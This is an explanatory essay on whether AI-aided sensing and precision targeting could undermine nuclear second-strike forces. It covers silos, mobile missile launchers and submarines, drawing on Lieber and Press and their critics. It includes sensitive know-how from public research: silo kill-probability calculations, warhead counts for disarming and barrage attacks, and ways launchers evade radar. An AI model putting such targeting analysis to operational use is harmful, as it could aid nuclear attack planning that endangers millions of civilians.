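# Whether AI-enabled sensing and targeting threatens nuclear second-strike capability

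## What a second strike needs, and why Lieber and Press think it is less secure

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in a surprise attack has little to threaten with, and in a crisis it has a reason to fire early. Strategists therefore care at least as much about an arsenal's survivability, the likelihood that enough of it would survive an attack to retaliate, as about its size. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which two rivals both have this capability, so each can destroy the other even after being struck first.

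Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is a disarming strike, which is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. Damage limitation has the more modest aim of reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear forces could do, by destroying them first or intercepting what they launch. A strike that destroyed nine-tenths of an arsenal might succeed at limiting damage even if the attacker still lost several cities to retaliation.

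There is no agreed number of weapons that must survive a first strike. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a book chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes an optimistic view in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. The American official Paul Nitze was much more pessimistic in the 1970s. According to *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), he feared that a Soviet strike could destroy most US land-based missiles while using only a small part of the Soviet force. He thought Washington would then hesitate to fire its remaining weapons, since the Soviet reserve could destroy American cities in response. Critics such as Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy answered that the strike would probably fail, and that no Soviet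 leader could count on American restraint.

Planners have three ways to help nuclear forces survive an attack. Hardening means shielding them with concrete and steel, by putting missiles in underground silos, aircraft in shelters and commanders in bunkers. Concealment means hiding them, as with ballistic missile submarines and mobile launchers, the road vehicles that carry and fire missiles. Redundancy means having more weapons, of more kinds and in more places, than an attacker can destroy at once.

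Hardening and concealment both have weaknesses. A state can hardly hide the digging of a silo, and the silo can't be moved once an enemy has found it. A mobile launcher or submarine is hard to find but easy to destroy, and an enemy breakthrough in detection could expose the whole force almost overnight, perhaps without its owner knowing. China appears to plan to combine the two methods by moving its mobile missiles from their garrisons to remote protective sites in a crisis. The missiles would be exposed on the way, and also at the sites if an attacker had already mapped them.

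### The argument of 2017

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Lieber and Press argued that all three protections are weakening. They were challenging the "theory of the nuclear revolution", associated with Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis. According to that theory, a state with a survivable arsenal need no longer fear conquest, so it can stop worrying about arms races, allies and strategic territory. Nuclear states have kept worrying about all of these. Waltz and Jervis attribute this to misguided policy, but Lieber and Press think it makes sense for the states to compete, because an arsenal that is safe today may not be safe in twenty years.

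Lieber and Press argue from three premises. First, better accuracy defeats hardening, because a silo that can withstand a near miss would still be destroyed by a warhead that lands almost on top of it. Second, better sensing erodes concealment, because more kinds of platform now collect more kinds of signal, at finer resolution and for longer, and transmit the data in close to real time. Third, redundancy has shrunk, because the world's nuclear stockpiles have fallen by about 80% since the end of the Cold War.

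Lieber and Press do not support their premises equally well. They base the accuracy claim on standard calculations. They base the sensing claim on the record of American submarines trailing Soviet ones, which Long and Green (2015) helped to document in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, and on a model of satellites and drones watching North Korean roads. They do little more than mention redundancy.

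Lieber and Press expect states to protect their nuclear forces with jammers, decoys and attacks on satellites, but they expect the states trying to find those forces to have the advantage. The searching state is usually richer, and the hiding state has to defeat many sensors at once. Fixing one weakness also often creates another. For example, a launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Lieber and Press think wealthy states can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost, but poor states with powerful enemies will struggle.

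Artificial intelligence plays a small part in Lieber and Press's 2017 argument, which does not depend on a breakthrough in machine learning. Their article lists it as one product of the computer revolution, alongside guidance systems, sensors, data processing and communication. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, likewise includes it among several advances that compound the effect of accuracy and sensing.

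### Silos

The argument is strongest for silos, but AI matters least there because the attacker already knows where they are. Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on how close it lands, how powerful it is and how much the silo can withstand.

Analysts reduce this to two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys the target. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all warheads land. If the shots scatter around the target in a circular normal distribution, the chance that one warhead destroys it is, in the form given by Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*:

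P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

The chance of destroying the target is 50% when the lethal radius equals the CEP, and 94% when the radius is twice the CEP. Lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive yield, so halving the CEP raises the chance as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

The chance of destroying a silo rises steeply as a missile's accuracy improves. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, calculated that a 300-kiloton ground burst would severely damage the hardest type of Russian silo within a radius of 137 metres. With that radius, the formula gives about a 32% chance of a kill at a CEP of 183 metres, the reported accuracy of the US Minuteman III missile in 1985. The chance rises to about 60% at 120 metres, the missile's reported accuracy after a guidance upgrade, and to about 80% at 90 metres, the figure Snyder uses for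 the submarine-launched Trident D5.

These percentages assume that the missile works. When Lieber and Press include the possibility of malfunction, they estimate that a US land-based missile had a 54% chance in 1985 of destroying a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, and a 74% chance in 2017. For a warhead launched from a submarine, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. The Belfer Center brief puts the 2017 submarine figure at about 90%. The difference probably comes from the assumed reliability. The traditional baseline is 80%, but Lieber and Press think modern missiles exceed 90%, and a warhead that almost never misses destroys the silo nearly every time the missile works. Some of the submarine improvement also comes from higher yield rather than better accuracy, because the 1985 figure is for the W76 warhead and the 2017 figure is for the W88, which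 has roughly five times the yield.

An attacker can improve the odds of destroying a silo by sending more than one warhead, but for decades this was limited by "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys another warhead. Warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least 3–5 seconds apart, or the first explosion destroys the next warhead. But 6–8 seconds after a ground burst, a cloud of debris forms over the target, and its particles, which can wreck an incoming warhead, take about twenty minutes to settle. An attacker could therefore fit in two warheads, but hardly a third. Lieber and Press point out that the cloud protects a silo only if the first warhead exploded and missed. A warhead that malfunctions on the way usually makes no cloud, and one that hits has already destroyed the silo. Most of the fratricide problem therefore goes away as misses become rare.

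Lieber and Press also describe a new fuse that senses whether a warhead will fall short or long and adjusts the height at which it explodes. This makes the more numerous W76 dangerous to silos as well. They add that crews can retarget missiles within minutes, so a reserve missile can replace one that fails during launch.

In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two Minuteman warheads per silo leaves 42 of 200 silos standing. An attack with two W88 warheads per silo is expected to leave none if reliability is 90% and missiles that fail during launch are replaced. Three warheads per silo give the same result without replacements.

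The phrase "expected to leave none" needs care, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, independent of the other shots. Philippe and Stepanov, who modelled fallout from attacks on China's new silo fields, report that US plans call for one or two warheads per silo.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used against 200 silos | Silos surviving, on average | Chance that none survives |
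|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | about 13% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | about 82% |

An average of 0.2 surviving missiles means there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives, even though the average rounds to zero. That is an excellent result for limiting damage, but it may not be good enough for an attacker who cannot accept losing a single city.

Assuming that two shots at the same silo fail independently also favors the attacker. A fault common to a whole class of missile would make both fail, and no state has ever tested hundreds of missiles in a simultaneous launch. Leitenberg listed uncertainty about reliability and accuracy in such a launch among the main reasons why estimates of these attacks varied so widely. Snyder notes that no single pressure marks the point at which a silo fails, since the length of the blast and the wetness of the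 soil also matter. If the victim launched on warning, the attacker would hit empty silos. Lieber and Press treat their table as evidence of a trend, which is hard to dispute, and not as a forecast.

Greater accuracy can also reduce the number of civilians such an attack would kill. A powerful bomb that explodes low enough to crush a silo throws up radioactive debris, and Philippe and Stepanov find that the fallout from strikes on China's silos could deliver lethal doses hundreds of kilometres away. A very small bomb can destroy a silo from high enough to avoid most of this fallout, if it lands within about 10–15 metres. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. Ten W88 warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula, while twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs destroyed the same targets with deaths comparable to those of conventional operations, as long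 as the sites lay outside cities. Aircraft would have to drop these smaller bombs, which is a serious limitation against a country with good air defences.

An attacker may not need nuclear warheads to destroy missiles in silos. Snyder calculated the probability that a conventional cruise missile could do so by burrowing into the ground beside a silo and exploding, which would shake the missile inside until it broke. Against the hardest silos he attributes to Russia and China, and with a CEP of 3 metres, the kill probability was 99.8% for the US Tomahawk and 92% for the smaller JASSM. Under his least favourable assumptions, these fell to 80% and 59%. The figures leave out air defences, and both missiles are subsonic, so the defender would have time to notice a large attack.

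The Scowcroft commission, set up by the Reagan administration, had already concluded in 1983 that the vulnerability of one part of the US force hardly mattered while other parts remained invulnerable, in Leitenberg's paraphrase. Snyder writes that the long American argument over silos was "mostly resolved by doing nothing".

### What they want done about it

Lieber and Press conclude that nuclear states will need better or larger retaliatory forces just to keep the deterrence they have, and that they should keep several kinds in case an enemy learns to defeat one.

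They also doubt the wisdom of further arms reductions. In the Belfer Center brief, they argue that cuts leave an attacker fewer targets, while the conventional weapons, missile defences and anti-submarine forces that threaten the remaining ones keep improving. Many supporters of arms control have held instead that cuts reduce the temptation to strike first. With two warheads per silo, on the same assumptions as in the table, the chance of destroying every silo is about 13% when there are 200 and about 60% when there are 50. This gives Lieber and Press some support, but only if the attacker keeps enough accurate weapons, which a treaty could also limit, and the victim has no nuclear weapons outside its silos.

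Lieber and Press are more hesitant about American counterforce forces. Such forces could discourage a weak nuclear state from escalating during a conventional war, and limit the damage if it did. They could also set off arms races and tempt a frightened opponent to strike first. Lieber and Press lean towards building them, largely because they think restraint would achieve little, since the United States will buy better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, and those also threaten nuclear forces. But in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they called a purely counterforce doctrine "a costly fiction", because American retaliation against Russia or China would kill millions of civilians whatever its formal targets.

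### The replies

Critics have mostly challenged the claims about submarines rather than the silo calculations. In a letter about a shorter version of the article, the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that it did not establish a significant threat to missiles at sea. Lieber and Press replied in March 2018 that the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and that new American submarines will have to evade the sensors of the next 30–40 years as well as today's.

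Ryan Snyder, whose silo calculations appear above, and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas wrote in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the 2017 article offered no technically valid basis for doubting the survivability of US missile submarines. In their view, Lieber and Press had assumed that gains in listening and data processing would continue, without regard to the limits set by physics. They argued that a proper assessment would begin with the greatest distance at which anyone can detect an American submarine, which Lieber and Press never estimated. Their objection seems right, and Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, has since made a public assessment that finds a threat to such submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But the objection concerns the American fleet, which has the quietest submarines. It does not show that Russian and Chinese submarines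 are safe, and Lieber and Press had said that the problem was greater for those fleets.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, was more favorable. He accepted that the trends undermine survivability, but thought the submarine argument was partly speculative because secrecy had forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence. He also thought readers might overestimate the danger to mobile launchers, since only a footnote warns that the North Korean results do not carry over to Russia or China. He added that whether a state attacks depends on more than the kill probability. Strong states have considered disarming small nuclear powers whose arsenals were already of doubtful survivability, but they did not go through with it in any of those crises. Fear of conventional war, alliances, norms and geography helped restrain them.

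Two MIT researchers, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, accepted the point about accuracy but thought it had limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia then kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. China's new silo fields have since weakened that objection. Lieber and Press replied more generally that many states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and run their forces from hardened command posts, which an attacker would also want to hit. This adds to the list of vulnerable targets, but it does not help an attacker destroy a launcher that has already left its shelter. Carr and MacDonald observed that the argument about those launchers has to depend on sensors, and they found that Lieber and Press listed improvements in sensing without a matching account of what states could do to hide their weapons.

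## Finding and tracking mobile missiles on land

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must image the right area, recognise the launcher among other vehicles, keep track of it between images, and strike it before it drives away. If any step fails, the launcher can still fire.

Machine learning speeds up recognition and fusion, the matching of reports from different sensors, such as a radar echo, a radio signal and a drone photograph, to a single vehicle. It can also help decide where to point each sensor. It does little to improve coverage or revisit time, the interval between two looks at the same place, because it does not add satellites. It also does not make the attacker's missiles fly faster.

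### Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors

Satellites that take ordinary photographs need daylight and a fairly clear sky. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that these conditions occur only about 30% of the time over land. Searches for mobile launchers therefore rely on radar, which works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives a sharp image of a parked launcher.

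Finding a moving launcher takes another technique, ground moving target indication. A truck driving towards or away from the radar returns an echo at a slightly different frequency from the ground around it, and the radar picks out the difference. This is hard from orbit, because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency far more than the truck's does. Canada's civilian RADARSAT-2 satellite has nonetheless shown that it can detect cars moving at only 8 km/h.

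Aircraft and drones carry similar radars and can watch one district for hours. But they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in wartime they have to survive its air defences. Hidden ground sensors can monitor a road junction for months or years, but someone has to install them.

### The North Korean model

The model of a war with North Korea in Lieber and Press's 2017 article is the best-known public attempt to combine these sensors. They assume that North Korea keeps its launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime and disperses some once a conflict begins. By then, American intelligence would have tried to map the bases, patrol routes and routines.

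Lieber and Press made a digital map of North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network a satellite could see past the mountains. Satellites passing up to 1,500 km to one side could see 90% of the roads on average, and a typical radar satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared their data, a satellite could pass as often as every 24 minutes.

That figure depends heavily on allied satellites. Lieber and Press count twenty military and intelligence satellites, of which only six are American. The rest belong to Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel. At 2.5 passes a day each, the six American satellites alone would pass about once every 96 minutes on average. Some gaps would be longer than that, and a launcher crew would want to use the longest ones.

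The model also assumes that a satellite can spot moving trucks across a strip 150 km wide. The article's notes cite a study in which RADARSAT-2 tracked ships at sea, and a personal assurance from one of its authors that the method should work for trucks on land. The method may well work, but trucks are smaller than ships and usually have more traffic around them.

Drones fill some of the gaps between satellite passes. Four drones circling 80 km outside North Korea could see 54% of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could inspect suspicious vehicles on 84% of the roads if each had five minutes to fly towards its target. Together, the two groups could cover 97%, although keeping the four stealthy drones on station would take at least twelve aircraft, not counting losses. The 97% is the share of roads covered, not the probability of finding a launcher, and the stealthy drones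 need another sensor to direct them.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that the weak point in the case for tracking mobile missiles is the assumption that satellite passes and drones could together track launchers in real time despite concealment and deception. In Inside Science, Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on missile proliferation, also questioned whether anyone could combine so much data reliably and deliver it in time to act. Better software could plausibly solve that problem, but it can't recover what happened when no sensor was collecting data.

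Lieber and Press accept that crews could dash between shelters when no satellite was overhead, but think the crews would have little margin for error. They also suggest that if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, a truck-sized radar blip near a missile base might be enough to justify a strike. A president would probably want much stronger proof before starting a nuclear war. The model gives good reason to think that North Korean launchers would have few safe places to drive, but Russia and China have more territory, more weapons and better air defences.

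### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher moving at 40 km/h can be 16 km away after 24 minutes. It could be anywhere in an area of about 800 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction, or anywhere on a 32 km stretch if it has to stay on a single road. If a missile then takes another 30 minutes to arrive, the area grows to about 4,000 square kilometres and the stretch of road to 72 km.

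An attacker who can't re-aim a missile in flight has to barrage the whole area the launcher could have reached. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) calculated how many warheads this would take against China's DF-31, a road-mobile intercontinental missile. He used an estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 km, and so clears 5.75 km of road, and China's average road density of 0.17 km per square kilometre. If the launcher moved at 40 km/h and a submarine-launched missile took 14 minutes to arrive, the attacker would need about 8 warheads, or 16 where the roads were very dense.

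The table applies Li's method to longer delays. The clock starts when the attacker last knows the launcher's position.

| Delay before impact | Possible area (sq km) | Warheads, single road | Warheads, average Chinese road density | Warheads, whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 270 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 7 | 37 | 76 |
| 54 minutes | 4,070 | 13 | 120 | 246 |

Li assumed that China would have about twenty of these launchers. At 8 to 16 warheads each, an attack would use 160 to 320 of the 1,632 warheads of this type that the United States then had on its submarines. He concluded that mobility alone would not save the force if the Americans knew where every launcher was at the start. If they lost sight of the launchers for one 24-minute interval, making the delay 54 minutes, the same attack on average roads would need about 2,400 warheads, more than the submarines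 carried.

A weapon that could be redirected in flight would not need a barrage. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new directions, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. Hypersonic gliders can, but over long distances they arrive only three to six minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual path. Faster image analysis would shorten the time between a sighting and the order to fire, but most long-range missiles would still take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets.

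### False alarms

If a country has 100 launchers and a million ordinary trucks, a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the trucks produces 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also finds every launcher, only about one alarm in eleven is correct. Fetter and Sankaran give a more extreme example, in which an error rate of 0.01% yields about 100 false targets for every true one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher.

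If the errors in a second look are independent of those in the first, only about one of the 1,000 false launchers would be misidentified again. But a truck that resembles a launcher once will often do so again, so many more would remain. Requiring two detections also misses more real launchers. If the classifier recognises 95% of them each time, it will miss about ten of the hundred at least once. An attacker can loosen the standard to catch those ten, but only by accepting more false alarms.

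Knowing where launchers are based is probably more useful than repeated looks. If the attacker searches only 10,000 trucks near missile bases, the same 0.1% error rate produces ten false alarms instead of 1,000. Lieber and Press calculate that a 150-km radar image centred on a garrison covers every road within about two hours' drive. Outsiders can find some of these bases from open sources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has used such sources to confirm an undeclared North Korean base at Sinpung-dong, which it thinks probably houses six to nine intercontinental missiles. Searching around known bases stops working once the launchers leave the area unseen.

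Recognition software can also fail when the view changes. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle and then had to find several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. That result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to current systems. Getting realistic training images is a more lasting problem. A country may not show all its disguises in peacetime, which would leave the attacker with nothing realistic to train on, and the run-up to a nuclear war would allow little time to adapt.

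In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher disguised as a common semi-trailer truck and weighing about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks of this kind on Soviet roads. An attacker would have needed other evidence, such as radio traffic or a record of the truck leaving a missile base.

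The more alarming forecasts rely on combining many sources of information. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects a breakthrough from "high touch" reconnaissance rather than from any single sensor. In this approach, drones, satellites, hacked computers, security cameras, phone tracking and informants repeatedly observe the same target. AI would direct the sensors, extract the target's position and pass it to the weapons. Bracken expects quick progress because companies are already developing the underlying technology.

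Bracken's argument is a good response to analyses that test one sensor at a time, since a disguise that works against radar may not work against an informant. But it is hard to tell how far any country has got because, as he notes, the programs are highly secret. The security cameras and phones he lists would also be easier to use in cities than in forests, where they are much less common.

### Hiding from radar, and the cost of looking harder

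Li also examined whether a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites could follow a DF-31 to a new hiding place. The United States never deployed the constellation, but his analysis still shows how a launcher can exploit the limits of radar. A moving-target radar detects only motion towards or away from it. A launcher driving at 20 km/h almost at right angles to the line of sight would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it would travel 200 to 560 metres. At a busy junction, the radar might then track another truck instead.

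Roadside buildings and trees give the launcher more time undetected. Three-storey buildings would hide it until the satellite was 51 degrees above the horizon, and above 70 degrees the radar could no longer pick out moving targets. Li put the chance of detection on such a road at less than one in four, and at almost zero on a road lined with trees. A crew could also cover the launcher with a box whose flat, slightly tilted sides would deflect most of the radar signal away from the satellite. Li estimated that cutting the launcher's radar reflection from 10 square metres to 0.2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

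Driving slowly makes a launcher harder for moving-target radar to detect, but it also shrinks the area that an attacker has to bombard. Li calculated that a barrage against a launcher moving at 20 km/h would take only two to four warheads. He therefore recommended moving a few missiles at a time in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, so that the attacker would not know where to aim. His calculations cover satellites but not the drones, ground sensors or informants that might detect a launcher under the trees.

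MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, tested satellite tracking more fully. He simulated constellations of radar satellites, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and modelled the resulting attacks on a peer and on a weaker adversary. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, cost a few hundred billion dollars, and be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. He thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously undermine mobile missiles.

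Satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion to build and operate over twenty years, and that each additional satellite would cost about $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Launch costs have fallen from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

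The saving is smaller than these prices suggest. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that one of the small radars can search only about a hundredth as much area as one of the large ones in the 2007 study, so replacing a single large satellite would take about a hundred ICEYE satellites. Those would cost $500 million to $1 billion, not much less than the large satellite. But they would revisit each location much more often, and an enemy would struggle to shoot down the whole constellation.

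Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently. That would weaken MacDonald's objection about cost and make it much harder for launchers to dash between satellite passes. It would not remove his objection about countermeasures. More viewing angles would help find launchers behind buildings and hillsides, but would do little to find launchers that are in tunnels or look like ordinary trucks.

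Tunnels and jamming also have drawbacks. A launcher underground is invisible to radar, but it has to come out to fire, and an attacker who has found the tunnel entrances can watch or block them. Jamming a radar satellite leaves other sensors working, and Lieber and Press point out that extra air defences or guards around a site can show an attacker where to look.

### Launcher hunts in practice

For years, the standard evidence that mobile missiles are hard to find was the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile Scuds. Long and Green argued that this was a poor guide to a nuclear war because the United States had invested far more in intelligence against the nuclear forces of its main rivals. They report that this effort produced successful new ways of tracking both mobile missiles and submarines. Their history usefully challenges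 the view that mobile missiles can't be found. But tracking some launchers in peacetime falls far short of knowing where all of them are at the moment of an attack.

A more recent case is Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in later waves. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Israel had spent years collecting intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into Iran.

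The campaign shows that a well-prepared air force can do serious damage to mobile missiles, but it is weaker evidence about a disarming strike. If Israel's figures are right, two-thirds of the launchers survived. Iran was also firing conventional missiles over several days, so each launcher Israel destroyed reduced the number of missiles Iran could fire later, but a nuclear launcher has to fire only once. A disarming strike also has to find launchers while they are still hidden, before a launch reveals their positions.

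Israeli aircraft could also operate over Iran more freely than any attacker could expect to over Russia or China. CSIS notes that aircraft and drones need air superiority to wait over an area until a launcher appears, and that the United States could not count on it in a war with China. Winning air superiority would take time and would warn the defender, who could disperse more launchers or fire their missiles. A sudden strike would avoid that warning but would have to rely on satellites, sensors already in place and any stealthy drones that could get through.

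CSIS is nonetheless pessimistic about China's launchers. It used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, which assumes that the launchers move to their protective sites in a crisis. In the model, very few launchers survive an attack that catches them in their peacetime garrisons. If they are on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend on assumed detection probabilities that nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can check. CSIS also thinks that such an attack would use too many American warheads if Washington had to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia.

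## Finding submarines at sea

A satellite can photograph a mobile launcher outside its shelter but not a submarine deep underwater, because seawater absorbs radar waves almost immediately and light within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is nuclear-powered and carries long-range nuclear missiles. The greatest threat to it is the attack submarine (SSN), which is also nuclear-powered and fights ships and other submarines. An SSN has to search until an SSBN comes within range of its sensors, detect the SSBN's sound against the background noise, identify it, and track it until the order to attack arrives. For a disarming strike, the attacker would have to track every SSBN at sea at once.

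*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) assumes that satellites can already find submarines in port or on the surface. The debate is about submerged submarines.

### Listening and false alarms

Passive sonar detects the sound a vessel makes and emits no sound of its own. It lets an SSN hunt without revealing itself, which is why Stefanick considers it the most immediate threat to SSBNs. But it gives only the direction of a sound and, at best, a rough distance. To work out the target's position, the SSN has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several places.

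Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can find a submarine that makes almost no noise, so navies rely on it more as submarines become quieter. But an SSBN can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it will usually hear the searcher first and can move away.

*Passive Acoustic Sensing of the Ocean* (Barclay, 2024) reports that navies have built passive listening arrays that can survey the entire Atlantic or Pacific. How much they pick up depends on how noisy the submarines are. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, both designed to be very quiet, collided in the Atlantic.

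Sonar software must repeatedly classify sounds as submarines or noise. As in the search for launchers, making the software more sensitive catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. Stefanick notes that a search involves thousands or millions of these classifications every hour. At a million an hour, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 24 false alarms a day.

False alarms can line up by chance into a plausible path, and the tracking software then follows a submarine that doesn't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose the real submarine even with unlimited computing power.

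### What better signal processing buys

Engineers describe passive detection with an equation in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels more means about twice the power and 10 more means ten times:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The source level (SL) is how loud the submarine is. The transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on the way to the listener, and the noise level (NL) is the background noise at the listener. The array gain (AG) is the benefit of combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to favour one direction. The detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand out for the software to report it with a tolerable rate of false alarms. The result is the signal excess (SE), and by convention a signal excess of zero means a 50% chance of detection.

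Machine learning mainly lowers the detection threshold. If software can recognise a submarine from a signal half as strong, the threshold falls by 3 decibels. The effect on range depends on how the sound spreads. In open, deep water it spreads roughly as a sphere, and transmission loss grows as 20 log₁₀ of the distance, so a 3-decibel improvement multiplies the range by 10^(3/20), or about 1.4. Where the surface and seabed trap the sound, it spreads more like a cylinder. The loss then grows as 10 log₁₀ of the distance, so the same improvement doubles the range. Water and seabed also absorb some sound, so the real gain is usually smaller.

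Doubling the number of hydrophones could also add 3 decibels at best. An AI gain of this size would therefore be valuable, but comparable to improvements navies already make.

Differences between one stretch of sea and another are often much larger. Stefanick cites measurements off China's Hainan Island in which a small change of direction altered transmission loss by 20–30 decibels. Shipping has been raising the noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, so about three years of that increase would cancel a 3-decibel gain. A Chinese naval study estimated that a large American seabed array in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 5 to 63 km, and that an array towed by a ship would do so at 1 to 6 km. Warming water may also shorten detection ranges, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) projects for most of the areas it covers.

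### The case for transparent oceans

Some researchers expect "transparent oceans", in which new sensors and data processing make submerged submarines findable, and they think sonar range is the wrong thing to focus on. A submarine is a huge steel object that disturbs the water, the magnetic field and the sound around it. In the strongest form of their argument, enough cheap sensors could detect some of these disturbances without any one sensor having a long range, and AI could then combine signals that are too weak to mean much separately.

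Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study, that the oceans were at least "likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, and "very likely" from some perspectives. They expected submarine designers to respond, but only enough to lower the probability from very likely to likely. If they are right, the oceans are likely to become transparent while the submarines that navies are now building are still in service.

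The Australian conclusion rests on expert judgment. Bradbury and colleagues listed broad developments, such as better underwater communication and autonomous vehicles, and gave each an initial probability of 50%. They then judged how strongly each would influence the others, and software combined their answers. This is a sensible way to organise opinions about a distant future, but it can't show whether a sensor will detect a submarine at 5 km or 50 km, which largely determines how many sensors a navy would need.

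Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, gave a more concrete account in 2025. He expects hundreds of uncrewed surface vessels to carry sonar, radar and magnetometers and share their data by satellite. AI would fuse the data, learn how submarines behave and predict where they will go next. Undersea internet cables could serve as microphones, since sound strains the optical fibres inside them. He thinks the oceans may become as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies in the twentieth century, although he calls this vision technically ambitious.

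Stupples points out that the US Navy's drone ship Sea Hunter has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. This is progress in autonomy, but tracking one submarine is much easier than finding a whole fleet.

The boldest numerical claim is that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. It comes from a paper by Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, which the South China Morning Post reported on. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Even if the 5% figure were right, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines escaped, assuming each one's chance was independent of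 the others'.

### Magnetometers, lasers and radar

Sanchez, whose 2026 assessment of the threat to SSBNs appears above, is much more sceptical. He finds that AI applied to passive sonar is the only proposed technology that can improve detection, and that its gains are incremental. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, his earlier summary of the research, explains why the others fail. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection. Space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. His judgment about AI relies on unclassified research, so a navy could have better software than he has seen.

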